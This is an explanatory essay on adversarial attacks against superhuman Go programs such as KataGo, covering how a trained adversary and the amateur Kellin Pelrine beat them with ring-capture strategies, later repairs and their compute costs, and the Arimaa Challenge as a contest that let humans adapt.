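Researchers could calculate how little anyone could win from Cepheus, but Go is too large for that kind of calculation. Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, by training a second program solely to beat it. KataGo did not change while the new program learned. The team published a first attack in November 2022, which some Go players dismissed. A second attack, in a later version of the paper, was harder to dismiss because an amateur on the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned it and beat several of the strongest programs himself.

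### Training a program against one opponent

KataGo had learned by playing itself. The new program, called the adversary, played against KataGo, called the victim, and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. The adversary could affect the game only by placing stones or passing, like any other player. It could also run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, as anyone with a copy of KataGo can, but it had no access to the network's weights.

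As in approximate best response, the adversary's search used this access to predict KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. The search could therefore rate a move highly even if any competent player would punish it, as long as KataGo's network was unlikely to do so.

This prediction was imperfect because it showed what KataGo would play without searching. Wang and colleagues also wrote a more accurate version that ran KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they mostly used the faster version.

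The adversary started with a random network, much smaller than KataGo's, which would have lost almost every game to a strong opponent. It had to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, which helped it learn even from defeats. It also improved by playing a series of gradually stronger victims, beginning with an early KataGo network that played without search and moving to a later one each time it was winning more than half its games. After it had beaten the strongest network without search, Wang and colleagues increased KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before each new step.

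The adversary in the second attack needed about 2,223 days of computation on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed at most about 14% as much computation.

### The passing attack

The first attack used far less computation, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary secures one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, scatters a few weak stones there and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

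Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would win easily. Under the computer rules, those stones stay on the board unless the stones around them are completely secure, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. A few scattered stones can therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and played on and won in the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

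According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a MetaFilter post, some people in the Go community dismissed this attack because it seemed to depend on quirks of one set of rules. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under those rules, and that they had switched off the optional settings that make it pass early to suit human opponents. So KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing.

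However, the attack is weak evidence about superhuman play. Without search, KataGo is only about as strong as a top-100 European player, and the attack stopped working once KataGo searched even slightly. When the adversary's search modelled KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% against 8 visits to 8% against 16. Beating KataGo without search did not always take skill either, since one older network lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random.

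Wang and colleagues stopped the passing attack with a rule that KataGo could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But in some positions passing is correct and any move loses stones, and another adversary learned to set up those positions. The main training run against the patched KataGo produced a more serious attack, which also worked without the patch.

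### The cyclic attack, step by step

The second attack aims to capture a large group that forms a closed ring. Pelrine used it as White against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, in a game that went as follows:

1. He built a small white group in the upper right, as bait. It was in place by move 36.
2. He let KataGo surround it. By move 95, he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the missing part of the ring.
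3. He surrounded the ring from the outside, which he had done by move 122. The black stones now had white stones both inside and outside them.
4. He removed the ring's remaining ways to escape before KataGo defended it. By move 210 it could no longer avoid capture, and KataGo resigned.

Meanwhile, the attacker must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The capture usually has to be big. In the game Wang and colleagues used to present the attack at a conference, Pelrine was about 50 points behind when the ring closed.

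A human opponent would normally notice the danger. In one of the trained adversary's games that Pelrine analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with a simple move at any time until move 189. He thought someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game like this, and often changed that estimate only a move before the capture.

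KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the comments on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point receives information only from its neighbours. To count a large group's liberties, the network may pass running totals from stone to stone. If the total arriving from the east is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the total passed west is four. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and count the same liberties again, so the group appears safer than it is.

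Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right. He estimated that large, weak rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo would have gained little in training from a more complicated method that handled them correctly. He also found that the misjudgment disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the position's other important features. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring by changing one stone strongly affected a few particular channels inside the network. These results are good evidence that the ring causes the mistake, but they do not prove that the network counts liberties twice.

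### How much search helps

The trained adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

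Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than any human in ordinary games. The ranges for one million and ten million visits overlap, so we can't tell from these games how much KataGo gained from that increase. More search clearly helped overall, but KataGo probably still lost more than half its games at ten million visits, nearly 17,000 times as many as the adversary used.

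Pelrine also examined ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But the adversary had also trained against stronger search and had learned to set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to escape came on average 6.4 moves before the capture in games with weaker search, and 8.4 moves before it in games that the fully trained adversary won against ten million visits. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

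Partway through training, the adversary mostly won by surrounding a large group with stones that KataGo could have captured at once, while the group ran out of liberties. This worked well against KataGo without search but hardly ever against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary later switched mainly to rings, and it began to beat strong search regularly only near the end of training.

The cyclic adversary remained a very weak Go player. *Human games*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, records four games by Tony Wang, a novice. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search still modelled human opponents as if they were KataGo,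 which may have lost it some games, although Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model would have made much difference. KataGo would easily beat players at that level, so the adversary's wins over KataGo come from a particular weakness in KataGo, another example of non-transitivity.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. According to Mezha.Media, he told the newspaper that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

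Pelrine's longest series was against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on KGS and the strongest bot available on the server at the time. He won 14 of 15 games under ordinary playing conditions. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The 95% range for his win rate is wide, from about 68% to nearly 100%, but a player of his rank would expect to win almost no ordinary games against such a bot.

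Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a handicap of three, five and finally nine stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues point out that a professional with a nine-stone start would win virtually every game against any person or program. The handicap also made the first step harder, since the bot's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's bait from the beginning. The stones he used to surround the ring had many gaps between them. The bot could have captured some of those stones or made its group safe, but it did neither.

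Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues present one game against each program at this setting and no win rate, so the games don't show how often he could win. KataGo used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, and FAR AI expected it to be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

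### The same weakness in other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the trained adversary on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. Others later reproduced the human version of the attack against five programs.

| Program | Trained adversary | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Won 97.3% at 4,096 visits | Pelrine won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot on KGS; others also won |
| Leela Zero | Won 8 of 132 | Pelrine won 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits and beat it at 100,000; others also won |
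| ELF OpenGo | Won 5 of 142 | Others won |
| FineArt | No result | Others won |
| Sai | No result | Others won |

Eight wins in 132 games is only 6%, and five in 142 is less than 4%. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* at first thought the low rate against Leela Zero meant the problem was mainly with KataGo. The commenter withdrew the objection after Wang, replying for the research team, calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best in the world. The adversary won at least that often against programs stronger than any human, although Wang, a weak amateur, could beat it.

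Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary had. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and only 4,096 in Pelrine's nine games. But the adversary was also handicapped because its search predicted the replies KataGo would make, and Leela Zero often played something else. Pelrine understood the aim of the attack, so he could respond to the moves Leela Zero actually played.

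Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three badly misjudged them. Another Chinese program, Golaxy, made similar mistakes in a video the research team had seen. Misjudging a prepared position is weaker evidence than losing a game, because an attacker still has to create that position in a game. But programs from several separate projects shared the mistake. They had similar networks and learned in similar ways, so testing one against another would probably not have revealed it.

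### Weaknesses that people already knew about

Go players and programmers had found several weaknesses in strong programs before Wang and colleagues' work. Their paper describes the main ones, based largely on discussions with Wu.

The best known is the ladder, one of the first tactics that beginners learn. One player repeatedly threatens to capture some stones, and the other can extend them in only one way each time, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. They escape if they meet friendly stones and die if they reach the edge or enemy stones. A ladder can take dozens of moves, and its result may depend on a stone in the opposite corner. Programs often misread ladders even with thousands of visits, so Wu gave KataGo a separate, hand-written ladder reader.

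Programs also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties, so Wu gave KataGo exact liberty counts for the stones on the board. Some complicated openings, especially the Flying Dagger, require unusual moves that programs did not find reliably. He added many of these variations to KataGo's training. Another trick, Mirror Go, is to copy the opponent's moves on the other side of the board. It wins occasionally, but the program usually has many chances to break the symmetry with a good move.

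None of these weaknesses let people consistently beat the best programs when those programs could search extensively. Players could sometimes win by repeating the key moves of a game that a bot had already lost, but they had to follow an exact sequence. The cyclic attack doesn't require one, so Pelrine could use it in different games and against different programs.

The team had some reason to suspect that KataGo had other serious weaknesses. One of Wang's colleagues, Michael Dennis, had built an artificial position that Black can always win by following a simple rule for connecting groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. This position inspired the project, but it did not involve rings. The team learned about the ring weakness only after the adversary had learned to exploit it.

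### Three years in public

KataGo had been public since 2019, so anyone could play the same version repeatedly, and enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had used either the passing attack or the cyclic attack before they did. Someone may have won this way without telling anyone, but a dependable method of beating the strongest Go programs would probably have become famous.

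Most people used KataGo mainly to get better at Go, so they had little reason to look for a trick that would fail against human opponents. Nobody was offering them a prize for beating it, as Valve had for beating the 2017 Dota bot. The passing attack was even less likely to come up, because it does not work when people agree on dead stones in the normal way.

Players were also unlikely to discover the cyclic attack by chance. Large rings are so rare that, as Wu noted, an important one in professional play usually makes the Go news. A player who happened to surround one would have had to keep attacking it while far behind, at a point where most people would resign. Anyone who checked KataGo's analysis before the capture would have seen the ring rated as safe.

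The adversary played about a million games during training. A person playing ten a day would need more than 270 years to play that many, although a good Go player would not have to start from random moves as the adversary did. The adversary also trained without a person's preconceptions about sensible Go, and was rewarded only for what worked against KataGo. After the adversary found the method, people could learn it quickly. By April 2023, Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, was demonstrating it in a video.

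### Does it count as human adaptation?

Pelrine adapted to KataGo the way people adapt to an opponent. He studied games it had lost, worked out why, and changed his own play to produce the same kind of position. During play, he had to recognise when to start each step and deal with moves he had not seen in the records. His results against Leela Zero and with a nine-stone handicap suggest that he had learned an idea, not just a list of moves. Preparing with a computer is also normal in competitive games. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* said that before a match with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, they would study his games with a computer and play any refutation it found.

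On the other hand, a machine found the weakness, which the public had not managed to do in three years. Engadget gave the machine some of the credit in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The commenter who had doubted the attack on other programs imagined querying a perfect simulator of Carlsen millions of times to find a trick that beat him. The commenter thought it would then be debatable whether you were really the one beating him. No one can copy a human opponent this way, but the adversary program had a copy of KataGo's network, and KataGo could not change its play while the adversary learned.

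Whether the machine's help matters depends on what the games are supposed to show. Pelrine's wins refute the claim that no person can beat KataGo, regardless of who discovered the method, because he chose every move himself. But they are poor evidence that people would have found the weakness by playing. People had years of access to KataGo and did not find it, so a test that relied on ordinary human play would probably have missed it.

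At the conference, Wang said that Lee Sedol's 2016 match against AlphaGo might have gone very differently if Lee had known about this weakness. That is speculation, since Wang and colleagues did not test the attack on AlphaGo. Lee would almost certainly have needed to know about it beforehand, because he had very little chance of discovering it in five games.

A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* pointed out that human experts would remember a method that beat them or hear about it from others. A frozen program, however, keeps losing to the same method until someone retrains it. KataGo's developers began training it on positions with rings in December 2022, but FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that new adversaries could still beat the retrained versions.

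## Whether repairing a weakness restores the claim

Repairing a program after a defeat creates a new version, and the old version's results may not carry over to it. OpenAI's 2017 bot changed almost daily, and Sumail beat a version that already had the magic-wand fix. The poker program Libratus changed overnight during a match against professionals. KataGo is better for studying repairs because anyone can download its old networks, attack each one and compare the results.

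A repair may stop only the exploit that someone has already used. A more thorough repair removes the whole class of exploits, which for KataGo would mean judging rings of stones correctly whatever their size and surroundings. A developer may also settle for making new exploits so hard to find that few people will succeed. Stopping a single exploit defeats people who copy it exactly, but it is not enough to support the claim that no human can beat the program, because a win by a slightly different method would also refute that claim.

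### Training KataGo on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. They added more positions as online players found other arrangements of rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

After the repair, the original adversary stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% before the repair.

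In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, again including Pelrine and Wang, used the same method to attack two later KataGo networks. They trained the May 2023 adversary further until it beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the team's attacks to KataGo's training. The team then started again from the May 2023 adversary and trained it against the May 2024 network, which it beat in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

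The higher figures don't mean that the extra training made KataGo easier to beat, because they come from two adversaries with different training schedules. The December network might have lost just as often to the later one. Still, after KataGo had trained on rings for 1.4 years, an adversary could beat it with a larger, more oblong ring than the original.

### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that did not involve rings. They took a copy of the original adversary from before it learned the cyclic attack and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against KataGo playing at 512 visits. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

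This attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It also depends on eyes, the empty spaces that a group surrounds. An opponent can't capture a group with two separate eyes. The attack goes as follows:

1. The adversary places stones inside KataGo's territory. They should die, but they are close to making two eyes.
2. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, for no good reason, and the adversary captures both.
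3. KataGo would now like to capture one stone back. That would restore the position from before its gift, so superko forbids it.
4. The adversary completes its second eye, and the group that should have died is safe.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at 98%. KataGo let the adversary save one group at move 347, when KataGo still seemed to be ahead, and a second mistake at move 366 decided the game.

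Wu explained in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the team's forum post about the research, that similar shapes turn up fairly often in ordinary games, where the gift does no harm, and that superko almost never affects which move is best. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's output stayed the same. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring, and the attack becomes much less effective at high visit counts.

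More practice with rings would not have fixed this. A developer who tested the repaired KataGo only against cyclic attacks would have missed it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs followed attacks that other people had found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by automating both attack and defense. They began with the June 2022 network, which predated the repairs, and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained the defender until its win rate stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play. They then trained the adversary against the new defender until the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached its compute limit.

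After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games against the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the ninth adversary beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every adversary used a ring. The rings differed in size, position, and especially the stones inside them, where the ninth adversary tended to use a very small group. These differences are subtle to a person and don't make the attack harder for a person to stop.

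The team then trained another adversary against the final defender, starting from the same early copy that had led to the gift attack. This adversary had never played the intermediate defenders, but it also ended up using a ring. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes how the adversary got the defender to build the ring out of bamboo joints, which are normally efficient because their stones are so well connected. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

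Wu's comments offer an explanation for why nine rounds did not cover the whole class. Rings can differ in size, in whether they contain an eye, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties each group has, and these features combine into an enormous number of cases. Rings are rare in self-play, and what a network learns from one case does not carry over well to the others. Once an adversary finds a case that works, its training does little to push it toward others. On this explanation, each round repaired one or two cases and left the rest.

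The repairs also reduced KataGo's playing strength. With 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth-round defender, a difference of about 115 Elo points. The team had accepted some loss of strength when it chose to use many more adversarial games than Wu did. KataGo is probably far enough ahead of people to remain superhuman in ordinary games, but a similar repair could make a program with a narrower lead lose that status.

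### Changing the network

Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, had suspected the network's design. He recalled that someone had first found the weakness in about 2020 or 2021, well before the adversary used it to win games. Because other programs also misjudged rings, he concluded that the problem was fundamental to AlphaZero's method with standard convolutional networks, whose layers pass information only between nearby points. If that is the cause, a different kind of network might remove the whole class of exploits at once.

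Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from the whole board within one layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 visits it reached the level of top humans, by their estimate, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

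Convolutional layers are therefore not the only cause. But the transformer had only 563 days of training on a V100 graphics processor, compared with more than 20,000 for the June 2022 KataGo network. The experiment can't show how a transformer trained as much as KataGo would perform, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper one might not have the weakness.

A mixed design looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on a million human games. By their measure, the cyclic attack had a 24% chance of success against this network, compared with about 70% against a purely convolutional network with the same training. They measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, so the result concerns an attack that already existed.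 KataGo's first repair did even better against the original adversary, but a retrained adversary soon defeated it.

### Which attacks a person could copy

Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and tried to reproduce their methods against the December 2023 network.

| Attack | Most visits at which Pelrine won | Earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 (no search) | Some failed because he was too far behind for the gift to decide the game |
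| Cyclic attack designed for the December 2023 network | 512 | More than 20 failed |
| Larger ring, designed for the May 2024 network | 4,096 | Two failed |

Several attempts at the gift attack failed at 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. In the cyclic attack at 512 visits, KataGo kept rescuing its ring in time. He finally won by making his last preparatory move a threat to capture stones attached to the ring, so it looked like a normal, valuable move. The team also reports that an expert could reproduce the attack on the transformer.

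The repairs made it harder for him to win. Before them, he had won almost every game against a KataGo bot and had beaten KataGo at 100,000 visits. His win on the third attempt at 4,096 visits is compatible with almost any success rate, particularly if he stopped once he had won, but it does show that a person could still beat a repaired network at a superhuman setting. He used the December network throughout so that he could compare the attacks, and these games are not evidence of how he would have done against the May 2024 network.

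He also had a machine's games to learn from. Online players had found new arrangements of rings after the original attack became public. This suggests that people can extend the idea once they know it, but it doesn't show that they could use the new arrangements to reliably beat a repaired network.

### Are attacks becoming more expensive?

Tseng and colleagues measure one kind of robustness by the least computation anyone would need to train an adversary that wins often enough. To compare programs, they divide this by the computation that went into the program:

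relative cost = computation to train the adversary / computation to train the program

An adversary needs no more than 100% of the program's training compute to win half its games, because a second copy of the program would win half. The figures below are upper limits, since an attack that needs less compute may exist. They include the compute used to train any earlier adversary from which the team started.

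| Program attacked | Attack | Adversary's win rate | V100 days | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |
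| Ninth-round defender | Cyclic, small inner group | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Ninth-round defender | Cyclic, with bamboo joints | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 | 467% |

(The original attack's relative cost is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training.)

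There is good evidence that the repairs helped. The cyclic attacks on repaired KataGo networks took at least 1.5 times as much computation as the original, and they won less often. Search also became a much better defence. The original adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits, whereas the best attack's win rate against the May 2024 network fell to 56% at 65,536 visits. Stopping a known attack takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that if finding attacks took much less computation, training on a large enough collection of them might fully protect a Go program.

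The compute figures are less encouraging in relative terms. KataGo's total training nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, from 21,681 V100 days to 41,511, yet the cyclic attack on the later network took compute equal to 9% of that total, compared with 10% for the original. Most of KataGo's training was ordinary self-play, so these totals don't measure the compute used for the repair. But attackers don't have to start again after each repair. The team needed only 293 more V100 days to turn its existing May 2023 adversary into one that beat the May 2024 network.

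Critics can also point to how simple the mistakes are. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not, at any point, take over some of its decisions and consistently get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in. None of the repaired programs passes this test. An amateur could nearly always save the ring from the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside it in time, and could counter the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

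A claim about human opponents should be judged mainly by how much effort a person needs to win. The repairs increased that effort, since a method that once worked in almost every game now took Pelrine repeated attempts. But they did not restore the claim that no person could beat KataGo.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying issue "still unsolved", because some large ring with the right combination of features will still cause a mistake. He added that people can often understand the idea from a few examples, whereas a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

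KataGo's design may also change. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the release notes for KataGo's May 2026 version, announced experimental support for training transformers, though the playing program could not yet run them. The release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 mention no specific repair for rings, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the developers can add training positions without releasing new software.

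The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply to the current one. The team also didn't attack the larger kind of network that, according to KataGo's training website, the developers first uploaded that month. The current network may be harder to beat, since KataGo has kept training. If the developers do switch to transformers, the team's experiment is a reason not to assume that the weakness will disappear. New tests are needed to find out whether people can beat the current network with rings, with or without a machine's games to study.

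### What to test after a repair

Replaying the old attack is too easy a test to be more than a first check. The original adversary won no games against the repaired KataGo, but after more training it won 47%. A useful test includes an adversary that trains against the new version, with at least as much computation as the earlier attack needed. The adversary's starting point also matters. Continuing from a successful attack finds variants quickly, while Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an earlier copy of the adversary.

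People should get another chance to attack the system, with access to the new version and the records of any successful attacks. The developer also needs to measure ordinary strength again, because the ninth-round defender lost games to its own starting network. Each result applies only to the network tested and the number of visits it used. Pelrine's win with the gift attack, for example, came against a network playing without search, so reporting it as a win against KataGo at full strength would be misleading.

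Tseng and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to keep updating the program while attackers are trying to learn how to beat it. An exploit might then stop working before anyone had perfected it. But the claim would then be about the program and the process that updates it, rather than a fixed version, and a fair test would have to last long enough for opponents to adapt to several updates.

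## Contests that gave humans time to adapt: Arimaa and poker

Some organisers have set contest rules that give people time to adapt. In the Arimaa Challenge, a yearly board game match held from 2004 to 2015, people could practise against earlier entrants and study each game before the next. Carnegie Mellon University arranged two poker matches, in 2015 and 2017, each lasting two to three weeks. In both games people won at first and a program won later, so the contests also include failed attempts to adapt.

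Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He wanted a game that could be played with a chess set but would be difficult for computers. Each side has sixteen pieces, ranked from one elephant down to eight rabbits. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far edge of the board. A turn consists of up to four single-square steps. Strong pieces can push or pull weaker ones, and a piece on one of the four trap squares is lost if no friendly piece stands next to it.

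David Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* puts the average number of legal moves at about 17,000 a turn, so deep search takes a great deal of computation. This is a problem for people too, but pieces move only one square at a time, so people can plan ahead and reuse much of their earlier thinking. Wu's Arimaa program, Sharp, won the Challenge in 2015, and he later created KataGo.

### The rules of the Arimaa Challenge

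Syed (2015) says he originally offered $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020. The page *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb* gives the rules for the first match, in February 2004. All the programs in the final stages ran on the same kind of ordinary computer, costing under $1,000, because Syed wanted the prize to reward better software.

To qualify, a program had to play at least 20 rated games in a public online game room. At least six had to be against people, and games against its own developers did not count. The four highest-rated programs then played off for the right to meet the human defender. From the play-offs until the end of the match, developers could not change their programs by hand, but a program could automatically analyze its games and modify itself.

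The defender could study past games between rounds and had time to do so, since the eight games were spread over two weeks. During a game, the defender could move pieces on a spare board but could not use anything that suggested a move. After the match, the play-off programs became available in the public game room, where players and rival developers could practise against them for the following year. Syed barred developers from future contests if they submitted a program that stopped working after a certain time or number of games.

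The first match had an obvious weakness because Syed, who was offering the prize, was also the defender, a choice he had made with his son Aamir. He won 8–0, despite giving up a rabbit at the start of the last game. After the second match, he changed the format so that three people played three games each, and the program had to win at least two games against each of them.

This is much harder than winning a majority of nine games. If a program wins each game with probability *p*, and no game affects another, its chance of winning the Challenge is

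[*p*²(3 − 2*p*)]³

The part in square brackets is the chance of winning at least two games out of three against one defender. A program as good as the defenders would win the Challenge one time in eight, or half the time if a simple majority were enough. A program that wins 70% of its games would still fail slightly more than half the time. But developers could try again every year, and an equally matched program that entered six times would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

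### Eleven years of human wins

The results below come from the organisers' page, *The Arimaa Challenge*. The rankings are based only on games between people and leave out substitutes, who replaced a defender for some games in 2007, 2008 and 2009.

| Year | Program | Defenders' rankings | Games won by humans – program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bomb | 1 | 8–0 |
| 2005 | Bomb | 5 | 7–1 |
| 2006 | Bomb | 1, 2, 5 | 8–1 |
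| 2007 | Bomb | 1, 9, 12 | 8–1 |
| 2008 | Bomb | 2, 3, 20 | 9–0 |
| 2009 | Clueless | 1, 2, 14 | 7–2 |
| 2010 | Marwin | 3, 10, 23 | 6–3 |
| 2011 | Marwin | 3, 7, 14 | 8–1 |
| 2012 | Briareus | 1, 2, 5 | 6–3 |
| 2013 | Marwin | 4, 6, 31 | 8–1 |
| 2014 | Ziltoid | 3, 12, 73 | 7–2 |
| 2015 | Sharp | 1, 4, 13 | 2–7 |

Before 2015, people won 82 of the 97 games. Four of the programs' 15 wins came in games where the human had given up a piece at the start.

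Bomb stayed much the same while its human opponents improved. Wu reports that Bomb's developer, David Fotland, stopped working on Arimaa after 2005, but the program kept winning the computer championship until 2008. In 2007 the top-ranked player, Karl Juhnke, won all three of his games against Bomb after giving up a dog in the first, a horse in the second and a camel (the second-strongest piece) in the third. The next year Bomb lost all nine of its games, even though its opponents played without a handicap. Humans improved partly because Arimaa was a new game and the best players were still learning it. But a player who can give up a camel and win probably also knows the program's weaknesses, as Pelrine did when he gave a KataGo bot nine stones.

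Using several defenders also affected the results. In 2012 Briareus beat the fifth-ranked player 3–0 but lost all six games to the top two, so it would have swept the match if the fifth-ranked player had been the only defender. In 2014 one defender, Max Manual, a specialist in playing against computers, beat Ziltoid 2–1, as did the 12th-ranked player. Manual was ranked 73rd, but he had played too few games against people for that ranking to be accurate.

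Games between programs were a poor guide to which program would do best against people. In 2012, 2013 and 2014, the computer champion did not play in the Challenge match. *The 2015 Arimaa World Computer Championship* explains that by 2015 the top two programs competed for the place in the Challenge match through screening games against people. If the organisers used the same system in the three earlier years, a lower-ranked program qualified each time.

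### Swindles

People had also found a way to beat programs from positions that looked hopeless, which Wu calls a swindle. Most Arimaa programs judged a position by adding up separate scores for features such as pieces and control of the traps. Wu explains that a losing player could sacrifice a lot of material to start an attack with a rabbit in one corner. The program would take the pieces, but Arimaa pieces move slowly, so its extra material elsewhere on the board could not arrive in time to stop the attack.

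For the 2015 version of Sharp, Wu replaced the simple total with an estimate of the chance that Gold, the side that moves first, would win:

*g* + *p* · (1 − *g* − *s*)

Here *g* and *s* are the chances that Gold or Silver will soon win or turn the game around through a rabbit attack, and *p* is Gold's chance of winning if neither does. Suppose Sharp is Gold and well ahead, with *p* = 0.90 and neither side threatening an attack. Taking the offered pieces would raise *p* to 0.97 but also raise *s* from 0 to 0.30. Sharp's estimated chance of winning would then fall from 90% to about 68%, so it should refuse the pieces, although a program that used only the ordinary score would take them.

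The swindle fix gained Sharp only about 15 Elo points in games against its older versions, whereas teaching it to place its pieces near the enemy pieces they could best attack gained almost 80. Self-play may have understated the fix's value, because Sharp's older versions, unlike people, presumably did not set these traps on purpose. Wu would have preferred to test against a variety of strong opponents, but no other available program was strong enough. He had a tool that checked his test results for signs of non-transitivity.

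### Sharp's victory

In 2015 Sharp won the computer championship and a preliminary fast tournament without losing a game. It then won 28 of its 30 screening games against people. In the Challenge it won the first six games, two against each defender, which met the winning condition. It finished 7–2 after Mathew Brown, the top-ranked player, and Jean Daligault, ranked fourth, each won a game.

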